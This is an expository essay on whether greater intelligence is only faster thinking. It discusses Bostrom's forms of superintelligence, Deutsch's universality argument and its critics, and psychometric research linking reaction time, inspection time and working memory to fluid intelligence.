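# Speed of Reasoning and Intelligence: Whether a Faster Mind Can Do Work a Slower One Cannot

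## What the question asks about speed and intelligence

Researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science disagree about whether greater intelligence is only faster thinking. If it is, a less capable mind would reach the same results given enough time. The alternative is that some work needs understanding that the less capable mind would never reach. In everyday speech "quick" can mean clever, and many intelligence tests are timed, but some differences between minds seem to involve more than speed.

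Two imagined reasoners each differ from an ordinary person in one way. The first is a copy of her that runs 1,000 times faster, with the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. The second thinks at her pace but sees connections that she misses. The fast copy gets through a year of uninterrupted thought in just under nine hours. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage about even faster minds from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom writes, a simulated brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

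Now suppose that all three have to add up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion. At three seconds an addition, the ordinary person needs about 95 years without sleep, and her fast copy needs about five weeks. The insightful reasoner notices that the first and last numbers add up to 1,000,000,001, as do the second and the second-last, and so on. She multiplies that sum by half a billion, the number of pairs, and finishes in a minute or so. But the fast copy does 95 years' worth of thinking in her five weeks and might well spot the pairing herself during that time, so she may lack only a hint. Much of the dispute is about whether more time always leads to the insight or does so only in easy cases like this one.

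The fast copy is also limited by the speed of her surroundings. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that an agent who speeds up while her surroundings do not has more time to reflect on each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of her own thought. If she wants to know whether a drug works, she still has to wait for the patients to respond. Hutter also notes that if her surroundings speed up by the same factor, nothing changes between her and them.

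### Speed, capacity and quality

The two reasoners differ from the ordinary person in different ways. Speed is how many steps of a given kind a reasoner completes per unit of time. Quality concerns which steps it takes, including the concepts, methods and judgement it uses, regardless of speed. Capacity is how much it can hold and relate at one moment. The fast copy has more speed but the same quality and capacity. The insightful reasoner has more quality, and she may also have more capacity, since seeing a connection between two ideas usually means having both in mind at once.

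Timing alone does not distinguish speed from quality, because someone who knows the pairing trick looks from the outside like someone who adds very quickly. Hutter raises the same difficulty for software. He asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent. He leaves the question open and concludes that a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. By the definitions above, a program that is faster because of a better chip has more speed, and one that is faster because of a shorter method has more quality. These definitions do not settle whether enough speed would lead a mind to the shorter method.

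Bostrom draws a related distinction among three forms of superintelligence, his term for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote his definitions in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". This last definition uses "qualitatively" to define quality, so it doesn't specify what the superior quality would consist of.

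*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares the three forms of superintelligence to three ways of becoming a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. According to the notes, Bostrom says the forms differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks that each is good at as it stands. Their indirect reach may be the same, because each form could eventually bring about the others. A fast enough mind might, for example, use its time to design a better one.

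### Four senses of "cannot"

People who disagree about what a slower mind cannot do often have different impossibilities in view.

Some tasks are impossible in principle, however much time and memory are available. Nobody can pay exactly seven pounds in two-pound coins, and the fast copy would still fail, only sooner, if she tried every combination. But this task is impossible for every mind, and the dispute requires a problem that is impossible in principle for one mind and possible for another. People disagree about whether such problems exist.

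Other tasks are impossible because they need more memory than a person has. Most people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. They know the method, but they forget the early partial results while they work out the later ones. Writing the partial results down solves this problem. Speed alone does not, at least for an exact copy of a person, because if everything in the copy runs 1,000 times faster, she also forgets 1,000 times faster and loses the partial results after the same number of steps.

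Speed also makes possible some work that nobody could otherwise finish within a lifetime or a budget. A person who reads a book a day would need about 27,000 years to read a library of ten million books. The fast copy would need about 27 years, if the library is digital and she does not have to turn the pages by hand. This advantage has a limit, since a library a thousand times larger would take her about 27,000 years too.

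In its most familiar sense, "cannot" means being unable to do something before a deadline. A student fails to solve the last problem in an exam, then works it out on the bus home. If she had thought 1,000 times faster, she would have solved it during the exam, and no one in the dispute denies this.

A faster mind can do work that a slower one cannot if the obstacle is a deadline or a lifespan. Speed alone does not remove a memory limit, and no amount of speed helps with a task that is impossible in principle. A task can also be possible in principle but require more resources than a person will ever have. Hutter's example is chess. A perfect strategy exists, and a player could in theory find it by searching every line of play to the end, as one can with noughts and crosses. Hutter calls this search infeasible in our universe, then adds that the universe might actually contain enough matter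 to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player.

### Terms from intelligence testing

Much of the evidence about people consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two measurements go together across a group. A correlation of 1 means they rise together perfectly, 0 means that people who are high on one tend to be neither high nor low on the other, and a negative value means that people who are high on one tend to be low on the other.

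Reaction time, the interval between a signal and a person's response to it, is one example. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, had 200 young adults watch a screen that showed one, two or four rectangles and press the matching key as soon as a plus sign appeared in one of them. In their statistical model, reaction times correlated at −0.42 with scores on a test of reasoning about shapes, so people who responded faster tended to score higher. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 18 percent. The link is fairly strong, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. The reasoning test also had time limits of three or four minutes for each part, so working quickly was an advantage on both measures.

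Mental speed tests measure how quickly a person performs tasks so simple that nearly everyone gets them right. Schmitz, Rotter and Wilhelm (2018), in *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests*, cite a classical definition under which anyone can solve such tasks given enough time. By this definition, unlimited time would eliminate any difference in who gets them right, but that may not be true of hard tasks.

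General intelligence, or g, is the statistical factor behind the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this pattern in 1904. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that John Carroll's later re-analysis of more than 400 studies found the pattern in every one, with a general component that accounted for around 40 percent of the differences in performance. Deary, Cox and Hill say the cause of the pattern is still unknown. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* reports that Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, that others have proposed mental speed, and that the debate is still lively.

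Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. A typical test shows an array of abstract patterns with one missing and asks which pattern completes it. Vocabulary and general knowledge belong instead to what psychologists call crystallised intelligence. Working memory holds information briefly while a person uses it, and is the closest concept in psychology to capacity as defined above. To test it, an examiner may read out a string of digits and ask for them in reverse order. Schmitz and colleagues note that some theorists think fluid intelligence depends mainly on the size of working memory rather than on speed.

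Testers have long disagreed about whether speed should count as part of intelligence. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* recounts one proposal that if two people answer the same questions correctly, the faster one is more intelligent. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone left speed out of his definition of ability. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* quotes him defining it as the level of difficulty at which a person has an even chance of success "in infinite time", which makes the student on the bus as able as the one who finished in the hall.

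The two ideas correspond to two kinds of test. A speed test has easy items and a tight time limit, and the score is how many items a person completes. A power test has items of rising difficulty and no binding time limit, and the score is how many answers are right. Most real tests mix the two, as *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* observes, and testers call a test speeded when the time limit keeps most people from reaching the end but the score still depends on right answers. Convenience was a major reason for the mixture, since time limits became a regular part of intelligence testing mainly with group tests, such as those the United States Army introduced in the 1910s.

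*Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* (2016) reports a definition under which a test is completely unspeeded if extra time would not change anyone's standing in the group. A test could meet this definition even if extra time raised every score by the same amount. Finding that a test is unspeeded therefore shows that the time limit does not lower slow workers' standing relative to fast ones, but it leaves open whether more time would help anyone solve harder problems, which is the central question in the dispute about speed and intelligence.

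### Terms from work on language models

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It produces its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and typically uses a similar amount of computation for each. Test-time computation is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation its developers used to train it. One way to increase it is to let the model write out a long chain of working before answering. Another is to have it attempt the question many times and then pick one of the attempts.

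A faster chip by itself only delivers the same tokens sooner. It is the closest engineering equivalent to a faster copy of the same mind, whereas extra test-time computation is like giving a person longer to think. Under a deadline, the two have much the same effect, because a faster chip can produce more tokens in the time available. Experimenters can hold a model fixed and vary its thinking time by large factors, then put the same questions to a stronger model given less time. Patience and fatigue limit how far they can do this with people.

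### The four views

One view is that thinking beings differ only in speed and memory, because people are already universal, meaning they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A second view is that intelligence rests on mental speed. The psychologist Arthur Jensen held this view, and *An examination of factors that may contribute to gender differences* summarises it as the suggestion that mental speed is a basic process underlying general cognitive ability. A third view is that a mind of the wrong kind cannot understand some things, however fast it is. Bostrom's concept of quality superintelligence presupposes at least a practical version of this. The fourth view is that the lesser mind could understand them in principle, but the time or memory it would need can grow so steeply that it never will.

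Some of these views are compatible. Jensen's claim is about why people differ, so someone could accept it and still believe that no human can understand certain theories. Someone who holds the cost view can accept everything that universality implies and still deny that universality matters much in practice.

People disagree about several questions that evidence could help answer. One is whether people who fail a hard problem would solve it if they had unlimited time. Another is whether a limit on how much a mind can hold at once keeps it from grasping some ideas even when it has paper to write on, since paper stores things but does not relate them. A third is whether many small steps, or many lesser minds working together, add up to what one greater mind does. For language models, researchers can try to measure how much test-time computation a weaker model needs to match a stronger one,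 and whether on some problems no amount is enough.

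## The view that thinking beings differ only in speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, thinks people can understand anything any other mind can. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he defends this view against the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

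Deutsch argues that brains and ordinary computers are already universal, meaning that with the right program either can process information in any way that a physical object can. On this view, another mind could compute better only by having more speed or memory. People can make up a shortfall in both, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper and more recently with computers. Deutsch rejects the idea that another mind could have a different kind of advantage, which no added speed or memory would supply. He says this is just another way of claiming that the world is not explicable, and amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. He writes that anyone who accepts a realm that only superhumans can understand might as well have kept the Greek myths.

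In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that thinks as people do. He writes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalise both.

### Why computers count as universal

In 1936, Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. The universal machine starts with another machine's table and input written on its own tape, and at each step it looks up what the other machine would do and does it. It therefore produces the same output as the other machine, though it may take much longer.

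Deutsch needs this to hold for every mind that could exist, and Turing's work does not show that by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that the thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by rote with pencil and paper. Whether some other physical system could do more is a separate question. Deutsch's own work in the 1980s dealt with physical systems, but the blog post *Why no AGI?* (2015) objects that he proved the universality of quantum computation, a broader notion than Turing's. The objection matters little here because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can work out anything a quantum computer can, though much more slowly for some tasks. Nobody has found a physical process that computes more than a Turing machine, or proved that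 none exists.

Speed would change what a machine can compute only if it were infinite. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary machine that performs its first step in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. It could work out whether any given program will ever stop, which no Turing machine can do for all programs. It writes down "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. After two moments the answer is correct either way. But a copy of a person who runs 1,000 or even a trillion times faster can compute exactly what the original can.

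### Universal explainers

In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why AIs would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch gave a hardware reason, the universality of computation, and a software reason, that people are what he calls universal explainers. This means that they can create an explanation of anything that has one. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people do this by guessing at explanations, criticising the guesses, and keeping those that survive.

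Deutsch expects the ability to create explanatory knowledge to arrive in a jump. One of the book's examples of such a jump is writing. In a script with a picture for each word, each new picture adds only one word that people can write. With an alphabet of a few dozen letters, they can write every word in the language, including words that nobody has coined yet. Computers made a similar jump when engineers went from calculators with a few fixed functions to machines that could run any program. *Book Review* explains that Deutsch thinks a creature either can create explanatory knowledge or cannot, and that if it can, it has no limit. He therefore rejects the common picture of a ladder of minds, with chimpanzees on one rung, humans on the next and advanced AI higher up, each with its own limit.

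Deutsch is more tentative about the jump than his admirers sometimes are. He calls it an assumption, which he makes because the relevant abilities seem to have arrived together in humans and because he knows of no plausible argument that they come in levels. Humans are his only case, and if they could explain anything from the start, it is odd that they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. Deutsch answers that early people used their creativity to copy their elders' behaviour, which takes some understanding of what the elders are trying to do, and that their cultures suppressed anything new. In the podcast conversation *Surviving the Cosmos*, Harris (2016) asked him to imagine seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand Turing's work. Deutsch replied that humanity was in this position for nearly all of its existence, and that the cause was culture.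 He may be right, but his answer makes universality hard to test, because it counts a people as universal whether they invent the computer or invent nothing for 100,000 years.

### Running a greater mind on paper

One way to support Deutsch is to imagine doing a greater mind's thinking by hand. If that mind is a program, someone could print it out and work through it with a pencil. No step would be too hard for her, because following a Turing machine's instructions takes no insight or ingenuity. If the greater mind would find a proof that no human mathematician has found, she would eventually write down the same proof. So an ordinary person could write anything a greater mind could, given enough time and paper.

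But she might not understand any of it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The objection to Deutsch requires only that the person with the pencil lack understanding, and hardly anyone disputes this about the man in the room. The best-known reply to Searle is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even though the man does not. If that is right, the greater mind, now running very slowly on paper, understands the new proof, and the woman with the pencil is part of its hardware.

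The simulated mind could also try to explain the proof to her. Rees and Deutsch disagree about whether she would ever follow the explanation, and the simulation doesn't help to settle that.

Deutsch doesn't have to claim that rote calculation is understanding. He uses "thinking" only for processes that can create understanding, and he says that computer programs so far have no idea what they are doing. He gave Patel a better reply, in answer to the suggestion that some minds have special hardware for love or mathematical insight. He argued that any such hardware is a piece of brain that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest. An artificial part that computed the same signals would do the same job, so someone born without the natural part could use the artificial one and have the insight herself, rather than copying it out.

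If minds are computations, Deutsch seems right that people could improve their minds with implants. But an implant that gives someone new concepts and better judgement improves the quality of her thinking as well as its speed or memory. Deutsch has shown that people could acquire that quality, but he hasn't shown that minds don't differ in it.

### Finite memory and fixed programs

Turing's universal machine has an endless tape, but a brain's memory is finite. A memory of n bits can be in only 2ⁿ different states, so some calculations are too big for it however long it runs. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch answers that the same is true of every real computer. His own computer has finite memory and will eventually break down, but it behaves exactly like a universal machine as long as he does not run into its limits. He told Harris that people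 have enough memory for thinking and could always add more. If an alien wanted to teach them something that took up a terabyte, and their brains held only about 100 gigabytes, no law of physics would stop them from adding memory.

Notes make up well for limited storage, but less well for a limit on how many things a thinker can hold in mind at once. If an idea makes sense only to someone who has forty things in mind together, a terabyte of notes may not help, because the reader still takes them in a few at a time.

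Brains are also much harder to reprogram than computers. Patel raised this by citing a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level, unable to do such things as add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, apart from those with serious brain defects, though many would first have to learn much of the culture behind it. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Patel answered that identical twins who grow up in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which looks like a difference in hardware. Deutsch replied that parents might be unknowingly responding to some unmeasured trait that the twins share. He added that software can be genetic too, and that this would not make it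 unchangeable.

Neither Deutsch's argument nor the twin correlation settles the matter. Deutsch rules out hardware because he thinks a quarter of the population is too many people for it to affect, but short-sightedness is at least as common and is certainly a matter of hardware. The twin correlation suggests that genes have a lot to do with how people differ now, but it is weak evidence of what the right teaching could achieve.

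Deutsch's remarks about chimpanzees clarify what he means by "can". He guesses that a chimpanzee's brain is large enough to run a human mind, and that surgeons who could rewire it neuron by neuron might turn the animal into a person, though he thinks it would be deeply immoral to try. In this sense, chimpanzees can understand quantum theory, whereas Rees was talking about chimpanzees as they are.

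### From computing everything to explaining everything

If a chimpanzee's brain could run a human mind, universal hardware cannot be what makes people explainers. A laptop is universal too, but it cannot explain anything without a suitable program. The existence of universal explainers does not follow from the Church–Turing thesis, although *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* presents it as a consequence. If some program would find the explanation of dark matter, a person could run that program by hand, but this does not show that the program already in people's heads will ever find the explanation or the program that would find it.

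To cover this gap, Deutsch relies on his claim that a limit on human understanding would be supernatural. But "explicable" can mean explicable to some possible mind or explicable to people. A limit that applied only to people could have an ordinary cause, such as a brain that evolved to form some concepts and not others. Chimpanzees' ignorance of quantum theory, for example, has an ordinary cause. Philosophers call such a limit cognitive closure.

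Deutsch would say that chimpanzees are a bad comparison because they do not explain anything. Once a creature can guess and criticise without limit, he thinks, it would be arbitrary for some explanations to stay out of its reach. This view has some support, since physicists understand atoms and galaxies, neither of which mattered to their ancestors' survival. Harris put the opposing view, that this success has been luck and does not guarantee more.

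A mind may also be limited in how well it searches for ideas, rather than in which topics it can understand. Deutsch himself describes the search for understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to check one by one. A program that printed every possible page of text would eventually print every explanation that fits on a page, but somebody would still have to recognise the explanations among the nonsense. A mind therefore has to guess well and recognise good guesses, and two minds with the same speed and memory could differ greatly in how well they do this.

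Deutsch accepts such differences but counts them as differences in knowledge. When he told Harris why he could not explain his work to a chicken, he mentioned the right knowledge as well as speed and memory, and he called creativity a kind of knowledge. So his full view is that thinking beings differ in speed, memory and knowledge, and that people can acquire whatever knowledge they lack. Much of what he calls knowledge is what other people call quality. The remaining disagreement is whether every mind that can explain anything at all could get from its present knowledge to the knowledge it would need, and universality of computation has no bearing on that.

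### Whether humans are general intelligences

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, argues that humans are not general intelligences. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so a single task that some machine can learn and no human can would prove his case. He lists several candidates that programs can do: estimating a person's face from a recording of their voice, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and predicting from a photograph of a retina whether its owner smokes.

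To show that no human could learn such a task, Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person processes information and checking whether she could finish learning it in 120 years, a generous lifespan. But this tests speed, and someone who failed might pass if she thought fast enough, so Deutsch could accept every result. Yampolskiy also limits his claim to people without computers, whereas Deutsch means people with any tools they can build, and people built the programs on Yampolskiy's list.

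Yampolskiy's examples are mostly skills, while Deutsch's claim is about explanations. An eye doctor who cannot tell a smoker's retina from anyone else's could still understand the difference once somebody had found it. Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that people are effectively unable to handle four or more dimensions. People cannot picture them, but mathematicians prove theorems about four-dimensional shapes by writing each point as four numbers instead of three. This supports Deutsch's claim, because by working with pencil and paper they come to understand the theorems as well as prove them.

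Yampolskiy takes one example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines a device, fitted in infancy, that randomly shuffles the fibres from one eye and keeps them in the new order for life. He says the child's brain would never learn to see as well as other people's, because its wiring suits signals in which neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the scene. If he is right, giving the brain more time to learn would not make up for the mismatch.

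With enough paper, though, the grown child could work out the original order of the fibres. Neighbouring parts of a scene tend to be similarly bright, so fibres that are often active together probably started out next to each other. She would have to compare about 500 billion pairs. She could then deduce from a list of active fibres that there was a cup on the table, but she would not see the cup unless someone built a second device to unshuffle the signals before they reached her brain. Deutsch is right about what she could find out, though LeCun may well be right about what her brain could learn to do unaided.

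Yampolskiy also predicts that AGI will discover laws of physics far beyond human understanding. His examples give this little support, because none involves an explanation that people have tried and failed to follow.

### How long it would take

If minds are computations, Deutsch's argument rules out one strong version of the opposing view, in which a greater mind produces results that an ordinary person could not produce however much time and paper they had. But the argument sets no limit on how long the person would need. If the greater mind took a quadrillion (10¹⁵) simple steps a second, a person with a pencil, at three seconds a step, would need about 95 million years to work through one second of its thought.

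Deutsch expects the technology that speeds up AGIs to speed up human thought as well, so nobody would have to run a greater mind's program with pencil and paper. He calls it a fallacy to think AGIs uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware. Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. An AI's developers can move it to a faster chip as soon as they have one, while a person would need an implant that nobody yet knows how to make. Until such an implant exists, she can run the greater mind's program on a fast computer and get the proof quickly, but she will understand it no better than if she had copied it out by hand.

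## The view that intelligence rests on mental speed

Deutsch treats a difference in speed as a shortfall that people can make up with the right hardware. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck gave speed a much larger role, because they thought some people are more intelligent as a result of carrying out simple mental operations faster. Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive*, argue against this theory. They describe it as the idea that minds differ in something like a computer's clock speed, the number of operations its processor performs per second.

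The theory is attractive mainly because it would explain g. Schubert (2016), in *The relationship between mental speed and mental abilities*, notes that the g factors from different sets of tests correlate almost perfectly, which suggests that some process or property of the whole brain underlies them all. Speed is an obvious candidate because every mental task takes time.

If mental speed only brought the same answers sooner, it would not explain why some people solve hard problems that others fail even with plenty of time. To account for this, the theory must explain how slow thinking can lead to a wrong answer.

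### How slowness could put a problem out of reach

Salthouse (1996), in *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition*, describes two ways slow processing could impair thinking. In one, which he calls the limited-time mechanism, a person spends so long on the early steps of a task that she has no time left for the later ones. *Recognition memory across the lifespan* gives the example of a listener who is so busy taking in the words of a conversation that he cannot think about what they imply, though he would be able to if the speaker paused more often.

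Salthouse describes a "simultaneity mechanism" that can put a problem beyond a slow thinker "regardless of the amount of time allowed for processing". Information in working memory fades, so a slow thinker may lose the first parts of a problem before the last are ready. Suppose that each part stays available for four seconds after it is worked out. Someone who needs half a second for each part can have eight available together. Someone who needs a full second loses the first part by the time she finishes the fifth, so she never has more than four and cannot solve a problem that requires six at once.

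Two people who take the same steps and differ only in how long each step takes could therefore differ in what they can ever work out. More time would not help the slower person, although it helped the student who solved her exam problem on the bus home. The idea dates back to at least 1927, when the psychologist Lemmon, whom Salthouse quotes, suggested that the most intelligent response is usually the one that takes the most factors into account, and that in a slow brain the first nerve centres to become active stop before the last ones start. Salthouse finds similar ideas in Jensen and Eysenck.

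This makes the theory harder to refute than it looks. People who fail hard problems even with unlimited time may be failing because they are slow. Peak and Boring suggested in 1926 that a power test may still involve speed but leave it out of the score, and Salthouse agrees.

The simultaneity mechanism works only if thoughts fade with time, at a rate that does not depend on how fast the person thinks. It would not help the fast copy, because her memories fade 1,000 times faster too. Salthouse reports that people forget at much the same rate throughout adult life, so a fixed rate looks like a reasonable assumption for ageing. He also allows that new information may push out the old. Speed does not prevent this if the new information comes from the person's own next steps, because five new parts take up the same room whether they arrive in two seconds or in five.

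Writing the parts down would help the slow thinker if she could read them back faster than she could work them out. If she read one part every quarter of a second, she could have sixteen available at once, provided that fading was the only limit.

Salthouse offers all this to explain why older adults do worse than younger ones on tests of memory and reasoning, but he denies that slowing is the only cause. When computers got faster, programmers wrote different programs instead of just running their old ones, and he thinks people whose minds slow down may also change their methods, for example by relying more on solutions they already know. So a change in speed may lead to a change in quality, which makes the two hard to separate in practice.

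### How closely speed and intelligence go together

Francis Galton, who ran the first studies of how people differ in reaction time, expected reaction times to predict mental ability. According to Schubert, his measurements were too unreliable to show it. Later researchers found a modest link. Schubert cites a review by Sheppard and Vernon of 172 studies published between 1955 and 2005, in which measures of mental speed and mental ability had an average correlation of −0.24. A correlation of that size means the two share about 6 percent of their variance.

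One common measure is the Hick task, which Borter and colleagues used with one, two or four rectangles. Each doubling adds one bit, the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and reaction time rises roughly linearly with the number of bits. Borter and colleagues' volunteers averaged 263 milliseconds with one rectangle, 321 with two and 402 with four. Schmitz and Wilhelm (2019), in *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, cite a meta-analysis in which intelligence correlated with reaction time at −0.18 for one rectangle and −0.28 for four.

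Inspection time is better evidence for the theory. A person sees two vertical lines for a fraction of a second before a mask covers them, then says which was longer. How quickly she responds doesn't matter. Her inspection time is the shortest exposure at which she still usually answers correctly. Some early studies reported correlations with IQ of around −0.9, but they used small samples with an artificially wide range of ability. Tsukahara and colleagues put the figure from later meta-analyses at about −0.3, or −0.5 after statistical corrections. This is impressive for such a simple task, but even the corrected figure leaves three-quarters of the variation in IQ unexplained.

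In the Hick task, the correlation between speed and intelligence rises as the task gets more complex. This is puzzling if basic speed is what matters, because one might then expect the simplest task to measure it best. Schmitz and Wilhelm see this as a challenge to the theory. Its defenders can answer that responding to a single rectangle consists mostly of seeing a plus sign and moving a finger, so it involves very little thinking to measure.

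### Time limits and added choices

Many of these studies used timed intelligence tests, so some of the correlation could come from the time limits rather than from any link between speed and reasoning.

Borter and colleagues describe two earlier studies that compared timed and untimed tests. The psychologist Philip Vernon and a colleague gave half their volunteers intelligence tests with time limits and the other half tests without. Mental speed correlated slightly more strongly with the untimed tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wilhelm and Schulze gave the same 367 people both timed and untimed reasoning tests. Speed correlated with scores on both, but more strongly on the timed ones, and they concluded that a timed score mixes reasoning ability with mental speed. The results may differ because Vernon used reaction times, whereas Wilhelm and Schulze used paper-and-pencil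 speed tests, on which people work through a page against the clock, as they do on timed reasoning tests.

Borter and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the time limit statistically. In each part of their reasoning test, they found the first question that at least one person had run out of time to answer, and assumed that lack of time mattered increasingly from that question on. They estimated one factor for reasoning, with equal weight on every question, and another for running out of time, with growing weight on the last questions. The correlation between reaction time and reasoning weakened from −0.42 to −0.32.

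They call this a slight decrease, and with 200 people it is hard to be sure that the two figures differ at all. If both figures are accurate, though, the shared variation falls from about 18 percent to 10. The researchers acknowledge that the method is imperfect, because people also get tired and learn the rules of the puzzles, which affects later questions more. Still, most of the correlation remained, so time limits are probably not the main reason for it.

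Their next result is harder to reconcile with the theory. They split each person's reaction times into a part that stayed the same in all three versions of the Hick task and a part that grew as they added rectangles. With the effect of the time limit removed, reasoning was unrelated to the constant part (−0.07) but correlated with the growing part (−0.48). Running out of time was related to the constant part (−0.29) but not to the growing part (−0.02). People who are quick to see a signal and press a key seem to get further through a timed test, but they do not reason any better.

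People who reason better tend to slow down less when there is more to decide. This may still be a kind of speed, the rate at which a person takes in information relevant to a choice. It may also be a matter of capacity, since the four-rectangle version requires a person to keep four positions and four keys in mind. Even that version is very easy, so Borter and colleagues would like the study repeated with harder tasks.

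### What goes into a reaction time

Two people may have the same reaction time for different reasons. One may decide quickly but move her finger slowly, while the other does the reverse. Psychologists separate these stages with the diffusion model, a mathematical description of simple decisions between two options.

In this model, a person deciding whether two letters match gathers noisy evidence that pushes her towards "same" at one moment and "different" at the next. She answers when the running total of evidence reaches one of two thresholds. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves towards an answer. The distance between the thresholds represents caution, because a larger distance makes mistakes rarer and decisions slower. The time spent on everything else, such as seeing the letters and pressing the key, is non-decision time. Researchers estimate all three from the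 spread of a person's reaction times and her errors.

In the model, if a person starts midway between the thresholds and the noise is fixed, her chance of being right is 1/(1 + e^(−va)), where v is the drift rate, a is the distance between the thresholds, and units are chosen so that the noise equals 1. Her accuracy therefore depends only on v times a. A slower thinker with half the drift rate can be just as accurate if she doubles the distance, though her decisions will take four times as long on average. But the model includes no forgetting. If old evidence faded as new evidence came in, her total would level off and waiting longer would help her little, much as in Salthouse's simultaneity mechanism.

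Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences*, fitted the model to data from 223 people aged 18 to 61. Fluid intelligence correlated at 0.39 with drift rate and at −0.40 with non-decision time. More intelligent people also set their thresholds closer together (−0.31), so differences in caution accounted for some of the differences in reaction time. Better concentration may also raise drift rate by providing clearer evidence at each moment, so a higher drift rate does not have to mean faster steps.

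For 122 of these people, the researchers had also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The recordings contain peaks at characteristic times after a person sees something, and psychologists associate some of the later peaks with attention and updating memory. These later peaks came earlier in people with higher fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.85, compared with −0.54 for reaction times. The −0.85 figure deserves some caution. Schubert and colleagues used two measures of how well a statistical model fits the data, and on one of them the model that produced this correlation scored 0.83, below their minimum of 0.90 for an acceptable fit. The intelligence test also had time limits.

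Tsukahara and colleagues think mental speed and intelligence are linked because good control of attention improves both. They tested 293 young adults on inspection time, reaction time, fluid intelligence and control of attention. In one attention test, a person has to look away from a flash on one side of the screen to identify a letter that appears briefly on the other. Fluid intelligence correlated at 0.38 with inspection time (scored so that higher meant faster) and at 0.67 with control of attention. After they accounted for attention and the other speed measures, inspection time had no clear direct link to fluid intelligence.

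Another of their tasks had people watch a blank spot on the screen for up to 12 seconds and then identify a letter that appeared for a quarter of a second. People with short inspection times lost less accuracy as the wait grew longer. The other speed measures did not predict how much accuracy people lost. Speed alone does not easily explain the link with inspection time, since there is nothing to do quickly during the wait.

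Tsukahara and colleagues say that their data cannot establish causes. Faster processing might make attention easier to control, rather than the other way around. Several of their attention tests also measured how short a deadline people could meet, and their reasoning tests had time limits. But they included separate measures of speed, and attention still predicted reasoning after accounting for those measures. Inspection time therefore looks like a poorer measure of pure mental speed than its simplicity suggests.

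### Old age and childhood

Salthouse's theory does best on ageing. In the data of Schubert and colleagues, older people had slower reactions and lower fluid intelligence, and differences in reaction time accounted for about 72 percent of the link between age and intelligence. They also cite a meta-analysis of 91 studies in which speed shared 71 to 79 percent of the age-related differences in mental ability. People with faster reactions tend to score higher whatever their age, so age does not explain the link between speed and intelligence.

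But the slowing that comes with age only partly resembles the slowing that goes with lower intelligence. Older people in the study had longer non-decision times and later electrical peaks, but about the same drift rates as younger people. Schubert and colleagues say researchers still debate whether slowing causes mental decline or is an early symptom of wider damage to the nervous system. It is harder to tell from their data because they tested people of different ages at about the same time. Younger generations might, for example, be both faster and better at reasoning because more of them have mentally demanding careers.

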